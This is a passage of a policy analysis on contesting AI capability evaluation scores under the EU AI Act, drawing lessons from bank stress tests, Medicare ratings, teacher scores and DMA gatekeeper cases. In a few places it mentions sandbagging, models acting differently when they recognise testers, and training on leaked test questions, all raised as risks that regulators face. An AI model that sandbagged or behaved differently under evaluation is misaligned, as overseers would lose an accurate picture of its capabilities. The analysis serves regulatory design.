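A provider can send the Commission reasoned observations if it thinks an appointed expert does not meet the Act's criteria. The Commission may end the appointment if those observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not qualify. In assessing independence, the Commission considers shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

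This standard makes it hard to remove an expert. A provider can use this procedure to object to an expert, but not to have the test harness changed. The rule on contracts may also affect some of the most experienced evaluators, such as METR, which has had confidentiality agreements with OpenAI. The Commission would have to consider that relationship, but the regulation doesn't automatically exclude an evaluator because of it.

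### Tests that the provider cannot reconstruct

The Commission may require a provider to disable logging of the Commission's access to the model, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, the provider might read the questions and train the model on them, or recognise the testers' traffic and make the model behave differently for them.

Without logs, however, the provider may be unable to reconstruct a disputed run. It might not know the prompts, the temperature, the token limit or how many answers the grader rejected. DeepSeek-R1's failure was fairly easy to spot because the results for each benchmark were public. A provider that received only a final score would have much less evidence. It could rerun the test with its own settings, but it couldn't show that the Commission had used different ones.

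The Commission therefore needs to keep its own complete record. The regulation does not explicitly require it to save full transcripts or give them to the provider after the test. The provider could ask for them as part of its file, but the Commission might withhold or redact the questions as confidential, especially if it planned to reuse them.

### Proceedings that may end in a fine

The most detailed procedural rights in Regulation 2026/1755 apply when the Commission proposes to fine a provider. The Commission first sends preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to answer in up to 50 pages, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. The Commission can ignore information that arrives late, though a provider may request an extension before the deadline.

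Fifty pages should be enough to explain a disputed score, with the transcripts and calculations in an annex. The time limit is tighter, because 21 calendar days include about 15 business days and the code of practice suggests 20 for most evaluations. A provider that waits for the preliminary findings before starting a thorough new evaluation could easily miss the deadline.

The provider can see the file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It gets every document the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see all the documents without redactions, except the internal documents of the Commission and its advisory bodies. The provider's employees cannot, so the engineers who know the model best may have to rely on an outside expert's judgement of evidence they haven't seen.

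These rules do not govern classification, which has its own, less detailed procedure.

| | Dispute over classification | Proceedings for a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of the procedure | Article 52, the Charter and non-binding guidelines | Article 101 and Regulation 2026/1755 |
| Warning before the decision | Draft letter before a rejection | Preliminary findings |
| Time to answer | None specified | At least 21 days |
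| Length of the answer | No limit specified | 50 pages, plus evidence |
| Access to the file | General right before a rejection | Only after preliminary findings |
| Full documents for outside experts | Not specified | Normally yes |

A provider can still dispute its classification in a case about a fine. If the Commission accuses it of failing to notify, the provider can answer that its model never met the condition. It then gets the more detailed safeguards, but only by risking a penalty. A provider that notified promptly and unsuccessfully contested its classification would therefore have fewer written guarantees than one that did not notify.

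The Commission has five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine, and investigative steps restart that period, up to a total of ten years. Providers therefore have good reason to keep old models, test software and results, since they might otherwise have to defend a score that nobody can reproduce.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It must have made an initial finding of an infringement, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. At that stage, a provider would gain little from a long debate about standard errors, but it could still point out an obvious fault in a test.

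### Challenging a classification as too low

The scientific panel is partly responsible for looking for missed triggers. Its work includes model classification and evaluation methods, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The panel reports its suspicions to the AI Office in what the Act calls a qualified alert.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts from the panel. A majority of the panel's members, currently at least 31 of 60, must support an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or ask for other measures. If it decides to do none of these, it closes the alert. The two-week period pauses while the Office waits for further information from the panel.

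Panel members may find it hard to build a case from public information alone. A member in charge of one of the panel's tasks can ask the Office to obtain documents from a provider if a third of the panel supports the request. The Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it declines, the panel could lack the data it needs for an alert about a suspiciously low score.

The regulation gives the provider no right to answer an alert before the panel sends it. This matters less because an alert does not classify the model. If the Office proposes to designate the model, the provider should have the right to be heard under the Charter, although the guidelines describe that right only for rejected arguments. An early reply could still save time if the panel has misread a score, and the panel can correct or withdraw an alert after sending it.

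The panel's expertise could also lead to objections. Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* lists among the members Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the JRC index proposal, and Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who worked on the JRC's study of which models count as general-purpose. The work of the JRC's expert pool also informed the classification guidelines (European Commission, 2025). If the EU adopted the index, a provider might object to a member judging a score from a method he helped design. That would be a reason to give the task to someone else, but hardly a reason to keep people who understand the method off the panel.

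There are no public signs of an alert so far. The panel held its second regular meeting, its first in person, on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

Other critics can use the complaint and whistleblower tools that the Commission launched in the summer, which The Brussels Times describes in *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A company that builds products on a model can complain about the model's provider through a separate channel. If the complaint leads to proceedings for a fine, the Commission must let the company comment before closing them. An independent researcher has no such right under the regulation and would probably struggle to challenge the Commission's inaction in court. The researcher's best chance may be to persuade panel members that the published score is wrong.

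### When the threshold is the company's own

Some US state laws, such as California's SB 53, rely on developers' own safety frameworks. Disputes under these laws would probably instead be about whether a developer applied its own framework too leniently.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to add extra security once a model can "carry out a complete cyberattack without expert help". The model succeeds 40% of the time in the company's own test, and the company concludes that the model is below the threshold. A former employee then gets 70% with a better harness. Because the framework sets no cut-off, people who accept the 70% can still disagree about whether it shows the ability the company described. The company might challenge the test's validity by arguing that the simulated targets were too easy, and its critics might answer that the company chose those targets.

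If a state took such a company to court, the state would normally have to prove its case, whereas an EU provider has to rebut a presumption. Most of the evidence would be in the company's internal test results and messages, which a court could order it to hand over. The state would often find it easier to prove that the company had skipped a promised test, or run it after release, than that the model had crossed a vaguely worded threshold. It could win on those grounds without a ruling on what the model could do.

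This may discourage companies from putting exact numbers in their frameworks, because a precise cut-off makes a breach easier to prove. But a number also protects a company that stays below it. If the framework specifies the test, the settings and a cut-off of 50%, the company that scored 40% can show that it kept its promise. The former employee's criticism then becomes an argument for changing the framework.

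A framework should also state whether a precautionary classification, such as OpenAI's for GPT-5.3-Codex, requires all the same safeguards as a confirmed one. Otherwise, if a company leaves one out, critics can claim that it broke its promise, and the company can reply that it never found the model to be above the threshold. Running the test again would not settle what the framework required.

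## How disputed measurements are contested in other regulated fields

AI developers have little case law to rely on, but banks, health insurers, teachers and online platforms have all challenged numbers that a public body used against them. Some showed that a single piece of data was wrong. Others disputed the method, the authority of the people who applied it, or the lack of any way to check the result. The remedies available to them depended heavily on which argument they made.

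### One wrong piece of data

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans within Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, rates each plan from one to five stars every year, using a weighted average of dozens of measures. Plans with at least four stars receive federal bonus payments, according to EMARKETER's *Judge orders CMS to recalculate UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage star ratings*, so half a star can be worth a lot of money.

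One measure is whether a plan's call centre can help people who speak little English. CMS places test calls in foreign languages, and a centre gets five stars only if every valid call succeeds. In 2024, a centre shared by several UnitedHealthcare plans failed one call. It got four stars for the measure, which lowered the overall rating of several plans by half a star.

The caller spoke French and reached a French-speaking agent, but the agent's voice cut out at once. The caller said "Hello?" in English and then waited in silence until the agent hung up about eight minutes later. Under CMS's published guidelines, a caller who has connected to an agent asks an introductory question, and the call succeeds if the agent answers yes within eight minutes. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas held that the call centre could not have failed to answer a question the caller never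 asked, and ordered CMS to recalculate the ratings without the call (*UnitedHealthcare Benefits of Texas v. Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, 2024). CMS appealed but soon gave up, and the appeal ended in February 2025 (*UnitedHealthcare Benefits of Texas v. Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services*, Fifth Circuit, 2025).

UnitedHealthcare argued that CMS had broken its own instructions, a claim that was much easier for a judge to assess than a statistical one. It could also have argued, but did not, that one failed call is weak evidence of poor service. If a centre handles 99% of such calls correctly and CMS makes 50 test calls, the centre has a 39% chance of failing at least one and losing its fifth star through bad luck.

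Other insurers have had less success with similar complaints. Humana contested three test calls, arguing that CMS should have let its call centre call back, according to Healthcare Dive. This resembles a developer's complaint that a test harness leaves out features the developer's customers use. A court dismissed Humana's first lawsuit because it had not finished its appeal within the agency, and Humana then lost a second lawsuit on the merits. Humana has appealed to the Fifth Circuit, according to Georgetown Law's *Humana v. Department of Health and Human Services*.

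Bank stress tests also depend on individual data points, though the calculation is far more complicated. Every year the Federal Reserve projects how much capital large US banks would lose in a severe recession. It uses the result to set a stress capital buffer, which a bank must hold on top of the ordinary minimum:

buffer = (starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio) + planned dividends for four quarters

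All of these are percentages of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones. If a bank's ratio would fall from 14% to 10% and it plans dividends worth 0.5%, its buffer is 4.5%. The buffer is never less than 2.5%. A bank whose capital drops below its total requirement faces automatic limits on payouts to shareholders and on discretionary bonuses, according to the Federal Reserve (2024).

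In June 2024, the Federal Reserve gave Goldman Sachs a preliminary buffer of 6.4%. The bank objected that the data included one-off costs, some of them from selling GreenSky, a lending business. The model projects future expenses from recent ones, so its projection in effect included such costs again. The Federal Reserve agreed and lowered the buffer to 6.2%, according to its *Response to request for reconsideration* (2024). It rejected Goldman's two other objections, which concerned the model itself. Before this, eight banks had asked for a lower buffer since 2020, all without success, according to Banking Dive.

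UnitedHealthcare and Goldman could each point to a specific item and ask for the same calculation without it. A developer could do this with a faulty answer key or with questions that a token limit kept its model from answering. This would be harder if the developer's complaint were that the whole test is too unlike real work.

### Faults in the method

In 2025, Morgan Stanley challenged the Federal Reserve's stress-test models and got its capital buffer reduced from 5.1% to 4.3% of risk-weighted assets. Two of its 14 arguments succeeded, according to the Federal Reserve's *Response to request for reconsideration* (2025). For a bank with $500 billion in risk-weighted assets, a cut of 0.8 percentage points would lower the capital requirement by $4 billion.

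One of the two disputes was about loans that Morgan Stanley records at market value. The bank's loan portfolio was unusual, and the model placed too much of the portfolio's losses early in the hypothetical recession, so the Federal Reserve used milder assumptions for these loans. The other was about a part of the test that assumes the bank's largest trading partner defaults and repays only 10% of what it owes. Morgan Stanley wanted a higher repayment rate. The Federal Reserve kept the 10% rate but applied it to the second-largest trading partner, because it decided that the largest resembled the governments and international institutions it already excluded.

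For each argument, the reviewers asked whether the data or calculations contained an error and whether the model was working as intended within published policies. A model can pass this check and still be inaccurate for a particular bank. For example, the Federal Reserve bases its projection of operational losses, such as those from fraud or lawsuits, partly on a bank's total assets. Morgan Stanley objected that this ignored its mix of businesses and internal controls. The Federal Reserve answered that the model was not meant to reflect them and did not change the projection.

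This strictness is justified because two banks with the same portfolio should get the same projected losses, and they would not if each could negotiate its own model. The Federal Reserve's policy is not to adjust projections for individual banks, which may be why it described the two faulty models as having failed to serve their intended purpose. The same reasoning would support a regulator that tested all AI models in one plain harness and rejected complaints that the harness suited some of them badly. But the regulator would have to state the test's purpose so that others could tell whether the test had failed.

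An unsuccessful objection can still improve the test in later years. After rejecting Goldman's arguments about the model, the Federal Reserve told its staff to look into possible weaknesses in the parts Goldman had criticised. It also agreed to give banks more detailed projections in future.

Teachers in Houston faced an even more tolerant standard when they challenged a method in court. Between 2011 and 2015, the city's school district rated them partly on how much their students' test results improved compared with the state average. SAS, a software company, calculated a growth score for each teacher and divided it by its standard error:

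teacher index = growth score / standard error

The district set its cut-off for an ineffective teacher at an index of −2 and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The index is a teacher's growth score divided by its standard error, so a growth score of −3 gives an index of −3 if the standard error is 1, but −1.5 if it is 2. This has much the same effect as a guard band, because a teacher at the cut-off is two standard errors below average. The teachers' expert still disputed the cut-off, because he or she saw no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99, although they led to different ratings.

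In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers argued that the scores were too biased and unstable to be a rational way of finding effective staff. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas ruled against them on this point, even after assuming that their criticisms were correct. The judge wrote that the US Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results". The teachers' case was also weakened because one of their experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with effectiveness, if effectiveness means raising results on standardised tests.

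The judge also cited a Tennessee decision about a similar system, in which the court accepted results at a 68% confidence level because a civil trial requires only 51%. The comparison is questionable, because a confidence level describes how often a method succeeds over many uses, whereas the civil standard concerns how likely a particular claim is to be true. The same confusion may arise when AI regulators and providers argue about standard errors in court.

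The Houston ruling is weak support for using a crude benchmark under the AI Act. The judge asked only whether the method was so irrational that the Constitution forbade it. A provider in the EU could ask whether the Commission had correctly applied the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which is a stricter test.

### Who was allowed to judge the result

UnitedHealthcare also objected to who had judged the disputed call. CMS had hired two private contractors to make the test calls, assess them and recommend whether to throw out contested ones. When UnitedHealthcare appealed, the contractors recommended keeping the result, and CMS repeated their reasoning almost word for word.

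The US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas held that this was unlawful. An agency may give private companies only tasks that need no judgement, such as collecting fees or gathering minor facts, unless Congress permits more. The court cited the contractors' remark that they "wanted to err on the side of caution" on a different call as evidence that they had used judgement. CMS had kept the final decision for itself, but the court did not think that was enough.

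This kind of objection can succeed even if the measurement is accurate, so it may achieve little. If UnitedHealthcare had won only on this point, the court would have told CMS to reconsider the rating without the contractors' advice, and CMS could have reached the same result. The court would also have sent the rating back if CMS's only fault had been not answering UnitedHealthcare's main argument. Only the finding that CMS had broken its guidelines led to an order to remove the call.

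Courts disagree about challenges to an agency's reliance on contractors. The insurer Alignment also argued that CMS had left key decisions to its contractor, but an appeals panel rejected the argument, according to *Alignment loses 2025 star ratings appeal against CMS* (Becker's). A provider would probably find this argument harder to make against the AI Office, because the AI Act expressly allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to conduct evaluations. It could still object if the Commission adopted an expert's conclusion without considering the provider's reply.

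### Checking and repeating a measurement

The Houston teachers had more success arguing that they could not check their scores. SAS treated its software as a trade secret and did not disclose it even to the school district, which never audited the results. The teachers' expert had much better access than any individual teacher and still could not reproduce the scores. The district admitted that mistakes could occur, but would not recalculate one teacher's score, because it would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis, which could change every other teacher's result.

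The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found this last point especially troubling, because a teacher could not be sure that her own score was correct unless everyone else's was correct too. The JRC index has a similar weakness, but its formula is public, so a provider can at least calculate its own score.

The judge relied mainly on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples were later destroyed. The controllers knew how the laboratory worked in general and had been able to question its director, but the appeals court held that they should also have had the chance to test the samples themselves. The test results were the only real evidence against them, and the laboratory might have mixed up or damaged the samples.

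A guard band like the one in anti-doping would not have protected the controllers against a sample mix-up, because a reading can be precise even when the sample came from someone else. Retesting the original sample is a better safeguard, provided there is also a way to confirm whose sample it is.

The Houston ruling let the teachers' claim about unverifiable scores go to trial, but did not decide whether the district had broken the law. The two sides settled in October 2017. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement by the AFT, the teachers' national union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on these scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them. The district also paid $237,000 in legal costs, but did not have to reveal the software, which remained SAS's trade secret.

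CMS has been more willing than the Houston district to correct results other than the complainant's. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Grants UnitedHealth Group's Request for New 'Star Rating'* reports that, after challenges by two insurers, SCAN and Elevance, CMS told all Medicare Advantage plans in June 2024 that it would recalculate their ratings for that year, which could also benefit plans that had never complained. An AI regulator that found a faulty question in its test would face the same choice between correcting one model's score and correcting every model's.

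### Correct numbers and a disputed conclusion

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accepted in court that its numbers were above the thresholds and argued that they did not mean what the law presumed. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places special duties on "gatekeepers", large digital companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets all of the following conditions:

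- annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, with the same service available in at least three member states
- at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU
- user numbers above both of those levels in each of the last three years

TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022, almost three times the threshold for gatekeeper designation, so even a large counting error would not have put it below the threshold. ByteDance argued that most of its market value came from its business in China and that its EU turnover was low. The Commission considered these arguments too weak to justify a full investigation and designated ByteDance a gatekeeper in September 2023. The EU General Court dismissed ByteDance's challenge in July 2024 (*Bytedance v Commission*, 2024)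 and, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union, rejected the argument about China.

To rebut the presumption, a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in doubt, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's little piece of heaven*. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket everyone looks small* notes that the Commission accepted Samsung's arguments and decided not to designate the company.

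That appeal reached a hearing in May 2026. ByteDance argued that a company needs only to "call into question" its status, not prove it wrong, as Crofts (2026) reported in *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*. The dispute matters for AI because the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models use almost the same standard as the DMA. But "manifestly" appears in the DMA itself and not in Article 52 of the AI Act, so a ruling against ByteDance would not necessarily settle the matter for AI providers.

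The General Court took a fairly broad view of the evidence a company could use. It noted that the DMA's underlying requirements, such as having a significant impact on the EU market, are not expressed in figures, and that a "qualitative" argument often relies on figures anyway. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities contains no figures either. A provider whose model exceeded a benchmark cut-off could therefore use the court's reasoning to argue that the Commission should also consider evidence from realistic tasks.

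### The burden of proof and the position during a dispute

In every case, the challenger had to act first and explain what was wrong. The cases differed much more in what effect the disputed number had while the challenge was pending.

| Challenger | What it had to show | Position during the dispute | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Detailed reasons to reconsider | New buffer not yet in force | 6 weeks |
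| Morgan Stanley | Detailed reasons to reconsider | New buffer not yet in force | 11 weeks |
| UnitedHealthcare | That CMS had acted unlawfully | Lower rating stood | 10 weeks at the agency and 8 in court |
| Houston teachers | That the scores threatened their jobs and they could not check them | District used the scores until it dropped them itself | 3 years to the main ruling |
| ByteDance | That the presumption was manifestly in doubt | Designation stood | 8 months in the General Court |

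The Federal Reserve's schedule normally leaves time to resolve a bank's objection to a new capital buffer before the buffer takes effect. The Federal Reserve normally announces preliminary buffers by the end of June, and they take effect on 1 October. A bank has 15 days to object, and the Federal Reserve normally answers within 30 days. The old buffer applies until the new one takes effect. Morgan Stanley's case took longer than usual, and the Federal Reserve (2025) published its final capital requirements in August without a buffer for the bank.

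UnitedHealthcare had less time because customers choose their plans between 15 October and 7 December. The judge ruled on 22 November, so many people may already have chosen a plan using the lower rating. In February 2024, the General Court refused ByteDance's request for interim measures. In Houston, 12 union members whose contracts the district had ended over low scores resigned, retired or moved to other posts without going through termination proceedings. The right to a hearing therefore did little for them, and the court ruled several years too late to help them.

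The reviewers also differed in their independence. The Federal Reserve gave the banks' arguments to internal experts who had not built the models, whereas CMS asked the contractors who had scored UnitedHealthcare's call as a failure whether they still agreed with that decision. Internal experts who did not produce the original result still work for the regulator, but they have less reason to defend it.

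The Federal Reserve did not allow either bank a hearing. It had already met with both several times or offered further meetings, and it saw no important facts still in dispute. This was quick, but it left outsiders with only the published letters. In its letter to Morgan Stanley, the Federal Reserve did not name the trading partner it removed from the calculation, so the public cannot judge whether removing it was reasonable.

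All of these challengers wanted a more favourable result. Companies rarely contest lenient treatment. A bank has little reason to point out that its buffer is too low, just as an AI provider has little reason to report a missed trigger. After Morgan Stanley's successful challenge, Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said he wanted the board to correct capital requirements "when they are too low, as well as when they are too high", as American Banker's *Fed lowers Morgan Stanley's stress capital requirement* reported.

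### Where the comparison with AI fails

A laboratory can test part of a urine sample and store the rest for a second laboratory to test later. The amount of cocaine the second laboratory measures does not depend on how hard it tries, as long as its equipment is good enough. A developer can likewise store an exact copy of a model, which, unlike urine, does not decay and can be tested as often as needed. But the model's score also depends on elicitation, and GPT-6 Astra's very different results in two harnesses were not laboratory errors. A second test can therefore show whether the first tester followed the instructions, but more evidence is needed to establish which instructions best reveal the model's capability.

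A strict retest would need the same model version, harness, prompts, tools, computing budget and scoring rules. Even then, the model's answers would vary by chance. A test that changed any of these conditions might produce better evidence, but it would be a new measurement rather than a check of the old one. The air traffic controllers did not face this problem, because both sides agreed on what they were looking for in the sample.

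Disclosure is also a bigger problem in AI, because the regulator may have to replace the questions in a capability evaluation once a developer has seen them. CMS publishes an example of its introductory question, but a call centre that knows the question still needs somebody who speaks French. The call centre can also hear a recording of a disputed call without gaining much advantage on the next one. The Houston teachers needed the software and other people's data to check their scores, so their main obstacle was a company's trade secrets. An AI regulator could publish all its software and still have a good reason to keep the questions secret.

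The incentives also differ. Insurers and teachers benefit from high scores, so a low score is unlikely to be deliberate. But a developer near a legal cut-off benefits from a low score, which weak elicitation or sandbagging can produce. ByteDance would also have preferred a lower user count, but it could not easily have removed 80 million people from its records for the count.

Monthly users and capital ratios also have more settled definitions than AI capabilities do. An annex to the DMA sets out how companies must count their users, and banks report their assets on standard forms. Stress tests are the closest comparison, because they estimate how a bank would perform in conditions that have not occurred. But even for stress tests, the Federal Reserve applies the same models to many banks each year and phases in the largest model changes over two years. An AI regulator could not normally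 take that long to change its evaluations, because they become outdated much faster as AI systems improve.

The rules that apply during a dispute are also hard to copy. A bank can keep last year's buffer until the Federal Reserve has decided, but a new AI model has no earlier classification to fall back on. If the provider's duties are suspended until the dispute is resolved, it may already have released the model by then, and it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. If the duties apply immediately, a provider that wins can't recover the time and money it spent on meeting them. By contrast, CMS could publish a corrected rating before the enrolment period ended.

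## Whether developers should have a right to contest, and in what form

A right to contest a score could range from a free recheck of a few answers to a full hearing that suspends the developer's duties for months. Writers on AI evaluation have said more about who should design and justify the tests than about appeals, but their proposals have fairly clear implications for how an appeal should work.

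### The case for a right to contest

The obvious reason to allow challenges is that some scores are wrong. Gekker and colleagues point out that an evaluation that is too strict can restrict a model unnecessarily, and people may then trust the evaluation less when a real risk appears. Challenges are worth allowing even if, as a sceptic could argue, a false trigger under the AI Act mostly leads to extra testing, security and reporting that a company training advanced models can usually afford. Checking a disputed answer key should still cost much less than a year of unnecessary duties. The limited burden is, however, a good reason to keep the procedure short.

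Fairness is another reason to let developers contest scores. Brundage and colleagues would let audited companies correct errors and supply evidence the auditors missed. The audit record would include the company's objections where appropriate, so readers could see how the auditors dealt with them. The case for such rights is stronger when the body that produces the score can also impose fines. An AI company usually has less at stake than an air traffic controller who loses a job over a drug test, so a simpler hearing may be enough. But if the company loses, both it and the public still need to know why.

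A right to contest could also protect small developers. A benchmark trigger would cover efficient models that the compute threshold misses, and some of these may come from companies with few compliance staff. But large companies may benefit most from a right to appeal, because they can afford better lawyers and more test runs. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) notes that powerful companies may support complex technical standards because these keep competitors out. A complicated appeals process could have a similar effect. The regulator could reduce the problem by offering to recheck marked answers for free, on a two-page request that a developer can write without a lawyer.

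A regulator that expects challenges has a reason to check its answer keys, publish standard errors and save transcripts. But it may also choose tests that are easy to defend, such as old multiple-choice questions, over long agent tasks that would give better evidence. It might also keep its published instructions vague, because the US Medicare agency lost its case against UnitedHealthcare largely because its instructions were specific. The law would therefore have to require detailed instructions and prevent developers from overturning a score just because another test is easier to defend.

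### The case against

Disputes take time, and people may be using a very capable model in the meantime. The usual answer is to keep the developer's duties in force during the dispute, as the AI Act does. This risk is therefore mostly a reason not to suspend duties, rather than a reason to refuse appeals.

The developer's control of the evidence is a harder problem, because it can run a test many times and submit only the lowest score. Fines help somewhat. According to Mondaq, the Commission's formal information requests must warn providers that they can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. But a developer that submits one genuine result has not lied, and its answer is incomplete only if someone asked for the other results. A contest procedure should therefore always require the developer to submit every run of the disputed test, with the settings used.

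An appeal could also expose secret test questions, which the developer might then use in training. Brundage and colleagues add that in biosecurity, the questions and answer keys may themselves contain information too dangerous to publish. Independent experts can examine the questions without giving them to the developer, but then the developer's engineers can't check the experts' work.

Disputes could put considerable strain on a small agency such as the EU's 36-person evaluation unit. If ten providers a year contested a score and each case occupied three people for two months, the disputes would take up the equivalent of five full-time staff, or about 14% of the unit. Outside experts could do much of this work, but Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors, who usually have far less money than developers, could turn down the riskiest models for fear of being sued over honest findings. Brundage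 and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. An appeal procedure might also help if developers had to use it before suing.

Companies could use appeals to gain more influence over how regulators measure them. Abdu and Jacobs argue that companies gain authority over AI policy by creating evaluations, because policymakers treat these tests as agreed technical standards and the companies as experts on the harms the tests are supposed to measure. There is little agreement about what makes a good evaluation, so companies can choose tests strategically. On appeal, a developer could present its own test, one on which its model does badly. The regulator can prevent this by considering only challenges to the official test. An objection on the public record is also easier to scrutinise than a private meeting.

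The most serious objection is that developers will contest only the errors that cost them money. Suppose a test produces ten false triggers and ten missed triggers, and a missed trigger does nine times as much harm as a false one. In the table, one false trigger counts as 1 unit of harm.

| What happens | False triggers left | Missed triggers left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appeals | 10 | 10 | 100 |
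| Appeals correct six false triggers | 4 | 10 | 94 |
| The same, but one capable model wins by mistake | 4 | 11 | 103 |
| No appeals, and the regulator finds six missed triggers | 10 | 4 | 46 |

Under these assumptions, one appeal that wrongly succeeds cancels the benefit of six that rightly succeed. The regulator would achieve far more by looking for missed triggers. If missed and false triggers were equally harmful, appeals would still be worthwhile after one wrongly succeeded, because the total harm would fall from 20 to 15. The numbers are invented, but a regulator that considers missed triggers much worse than false ones should make appeals accurate and put at least as much effort into checking low scores.

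### What industry and safety groups asked for

The Commission's consultation on its rules for evaluations and fines, which closed in April 2026, shows where the main groups disagree. It covered access, deadlines and independent experts, which would also matter in a dispute about a benchmark cut-off, although the consultation did not concern one.

CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies, said the draft "would benefit from significant improvements" in three areas. BSA (2026), a trade association for business software companies, was concerned about the scope of the Commission's access to models. The draft listed many kinds of access, including the same access that a provider's employees have, but did not limit the Commission to that list. BSA said the regulation should "remain within the scope agreed by co-legislators".

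The Future of Life Institute welcomed the same list, and Uuk argued on its behalf that a list more detailed than the AI Act's wording would reduce the risk of long legal battles. BSA reasonably argues that a provider should know what it may have to hand over. But a provider that says an official score is too high is asking the regulator to investigate its model, and it can hardly expect to succeed if it refuses the access needed to test its claim. A contest procedure could make this access a condition of the challenge.

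Each side got some of what it wanted, although the European Commission may have had other reasons for its changes. The draft gave providers at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), and the final text gives them at least 21. Uuk had complained that the draft did not require experts to declare their interests, and the Commission added that requirement. The final text still leaves the list of possible forms of access open-ended, but it requires access to be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation.

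### Challenging the method before the test

Gekker and colleagues want thresholds settled in advance and "not debated during evaluation". They consider disagreements at the design stage far less damaging than disputes over the final assessment. At the design stage, nobody knows exactly which models will fall just above the line, so companies have less reason to support whichever method favours their own models.

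*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper by researchers at the research organisation RAND and the think tank Interface, proposes a permanent group of independent researchers to write and update EU standards for evaluations. The standards would promote four qualities, which the last column of the table extends to disputes.

| Quality | What it means | When to contest it |
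|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is true within the test and does not come from a faulty method | Mostly after the test |
| External validity | The result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test | Before the test |
| Reproducibility | The same data, code and conditions give consistent results | After the test |
| Portability | Different organisations can easily run the test on their own equipment | Before the test |

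Paskov and colleagues suggest standards for internal validity that include fixed sample sizes, disclosure of the test conditions and evidence that the questions were not in the training data. With such standards, a developer could point to a specific requirement that the testers had broken, as UnitedHealthcare did. Paskov and colleagues warn that rigid standards could hold back a young field, so the group would have to keep revising them.

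They suggest placing the group within the EU's scientific panel or its advisory forum, which represents companies, civil society and others. The panel seems better suited to checking statistics and answer keys. The forum would be a better place to discuss how the regulator should weigh false triggers against missed ones, because technical experts have no special authority on that question.

Abdu and Jacobs would probably consider a purely technical group incomplete. They argue that people in other fields first agree on a standard and then evaluate products against it, whereas AI companies often publish a test before anyone has agreed on what it should show. They want standards to come first, set through procedures that represent the public as well as experts and industry. They do not claim that this would remove politics from evaluation. Companies can also dominate a consultation, since they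 can send more people and longer submissions than most critics. The regulator could pay independent researchers to review the proposed test, and could publish its responses to all sides.

Early consultation can replace only some later challenges. Reviewers can't check questions that are kept secret from them, and some faults appear only after the test has been run on many models. A developer may also have entered the market after the consultation ended. A sensible rule would normally bar objections to the method once the test is in force, but allow a later challenge to a serious fault that nobody could reasonably have found earlier.

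### Grounds and burden of proof after the test

A list of accepted grounds would keep most later disputes small. The list could include:

- marking that rejected correct answers or accepted wrong ones
- a departure from the published instructions
- a technical failure, such as a token limit that stopped the model from answering
- test questions in the model's training data, if a test on new questions confirms that they raised the score

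A token limit normally lowers a score, so that ground would be more useful to a critic than to a developer. The list would leave out complaints that the cut-off is too low or that the test is too unlike real work, which belong in the consultation. It would also leave out chance error, which the decision rule and routine retests near the cut-off should already cover.

Barnett and Thiergart would put most of the burden of proof on developers, who would have to justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. One assumption is that a model that fails the test task cannot do the more dangerous task. This may be false if the model can reach the same result in a way the test designers did not foresee. For example, a model with a low score on a hacking test might still be able to cause the same harm by another method.

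But Barnett and Thiergart also write that without justified assumptions, nobody should draw conclusions about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests. A developer could use this principle against a regulator that treats a high score as proof of general ability, so the regulator should publish its assumptions too. Barnett and Thiergart would require a developer's assumptions to be very probably true because they want to prevent catastrophic harm. That standard seems too strict for a rule that mainly requires more testing and reporting.

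Splitting the burden of proof would be fairer. The developer would first have to identify a specific fault and show how it could have changed the classification. The regulator would then have to correct the fault, or show that the model still belongs in the class without the disputed evidence. This would stop developers from using general complaints about benchmarks to delay a decision, without making them prove what only the regulator's records can show. The final decision should use the same standard of proof as the original classification. Otherwise, two models with identical evidence could be placed in different classes because one developer appealed.

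### Duties and deadlines during the dispute

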